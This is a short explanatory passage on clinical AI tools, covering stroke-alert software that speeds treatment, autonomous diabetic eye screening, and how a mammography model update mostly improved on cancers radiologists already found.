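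When minutes matter, an expert can check the machine's finding while the team prepares for treatment. In a trial at four American stroke centres, software that detected a blocked brain artery and messaged the treatment team shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. A false alarm wastes some preparation, but doctors can still examine the scan before they operate. Requiring a radiologist to approve every alert before it goes out would lose some of the time saved.

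Some programs work without an expert checking their negative results. Sánchez cites a study of 900 people with diabetes in which software checked photographs of the eye for damage, with no specialist reviewing them, and had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Screening this way makes most sense where patients would otherwise not be examined, since a specialist can examine those the software flags.

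A more accurate program does not always help an expert more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial mammography program. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update improved the program mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. A hospital choosing software to catch its radiologists' mistakes should therefore compare programs on the cancers its radiologists missed.
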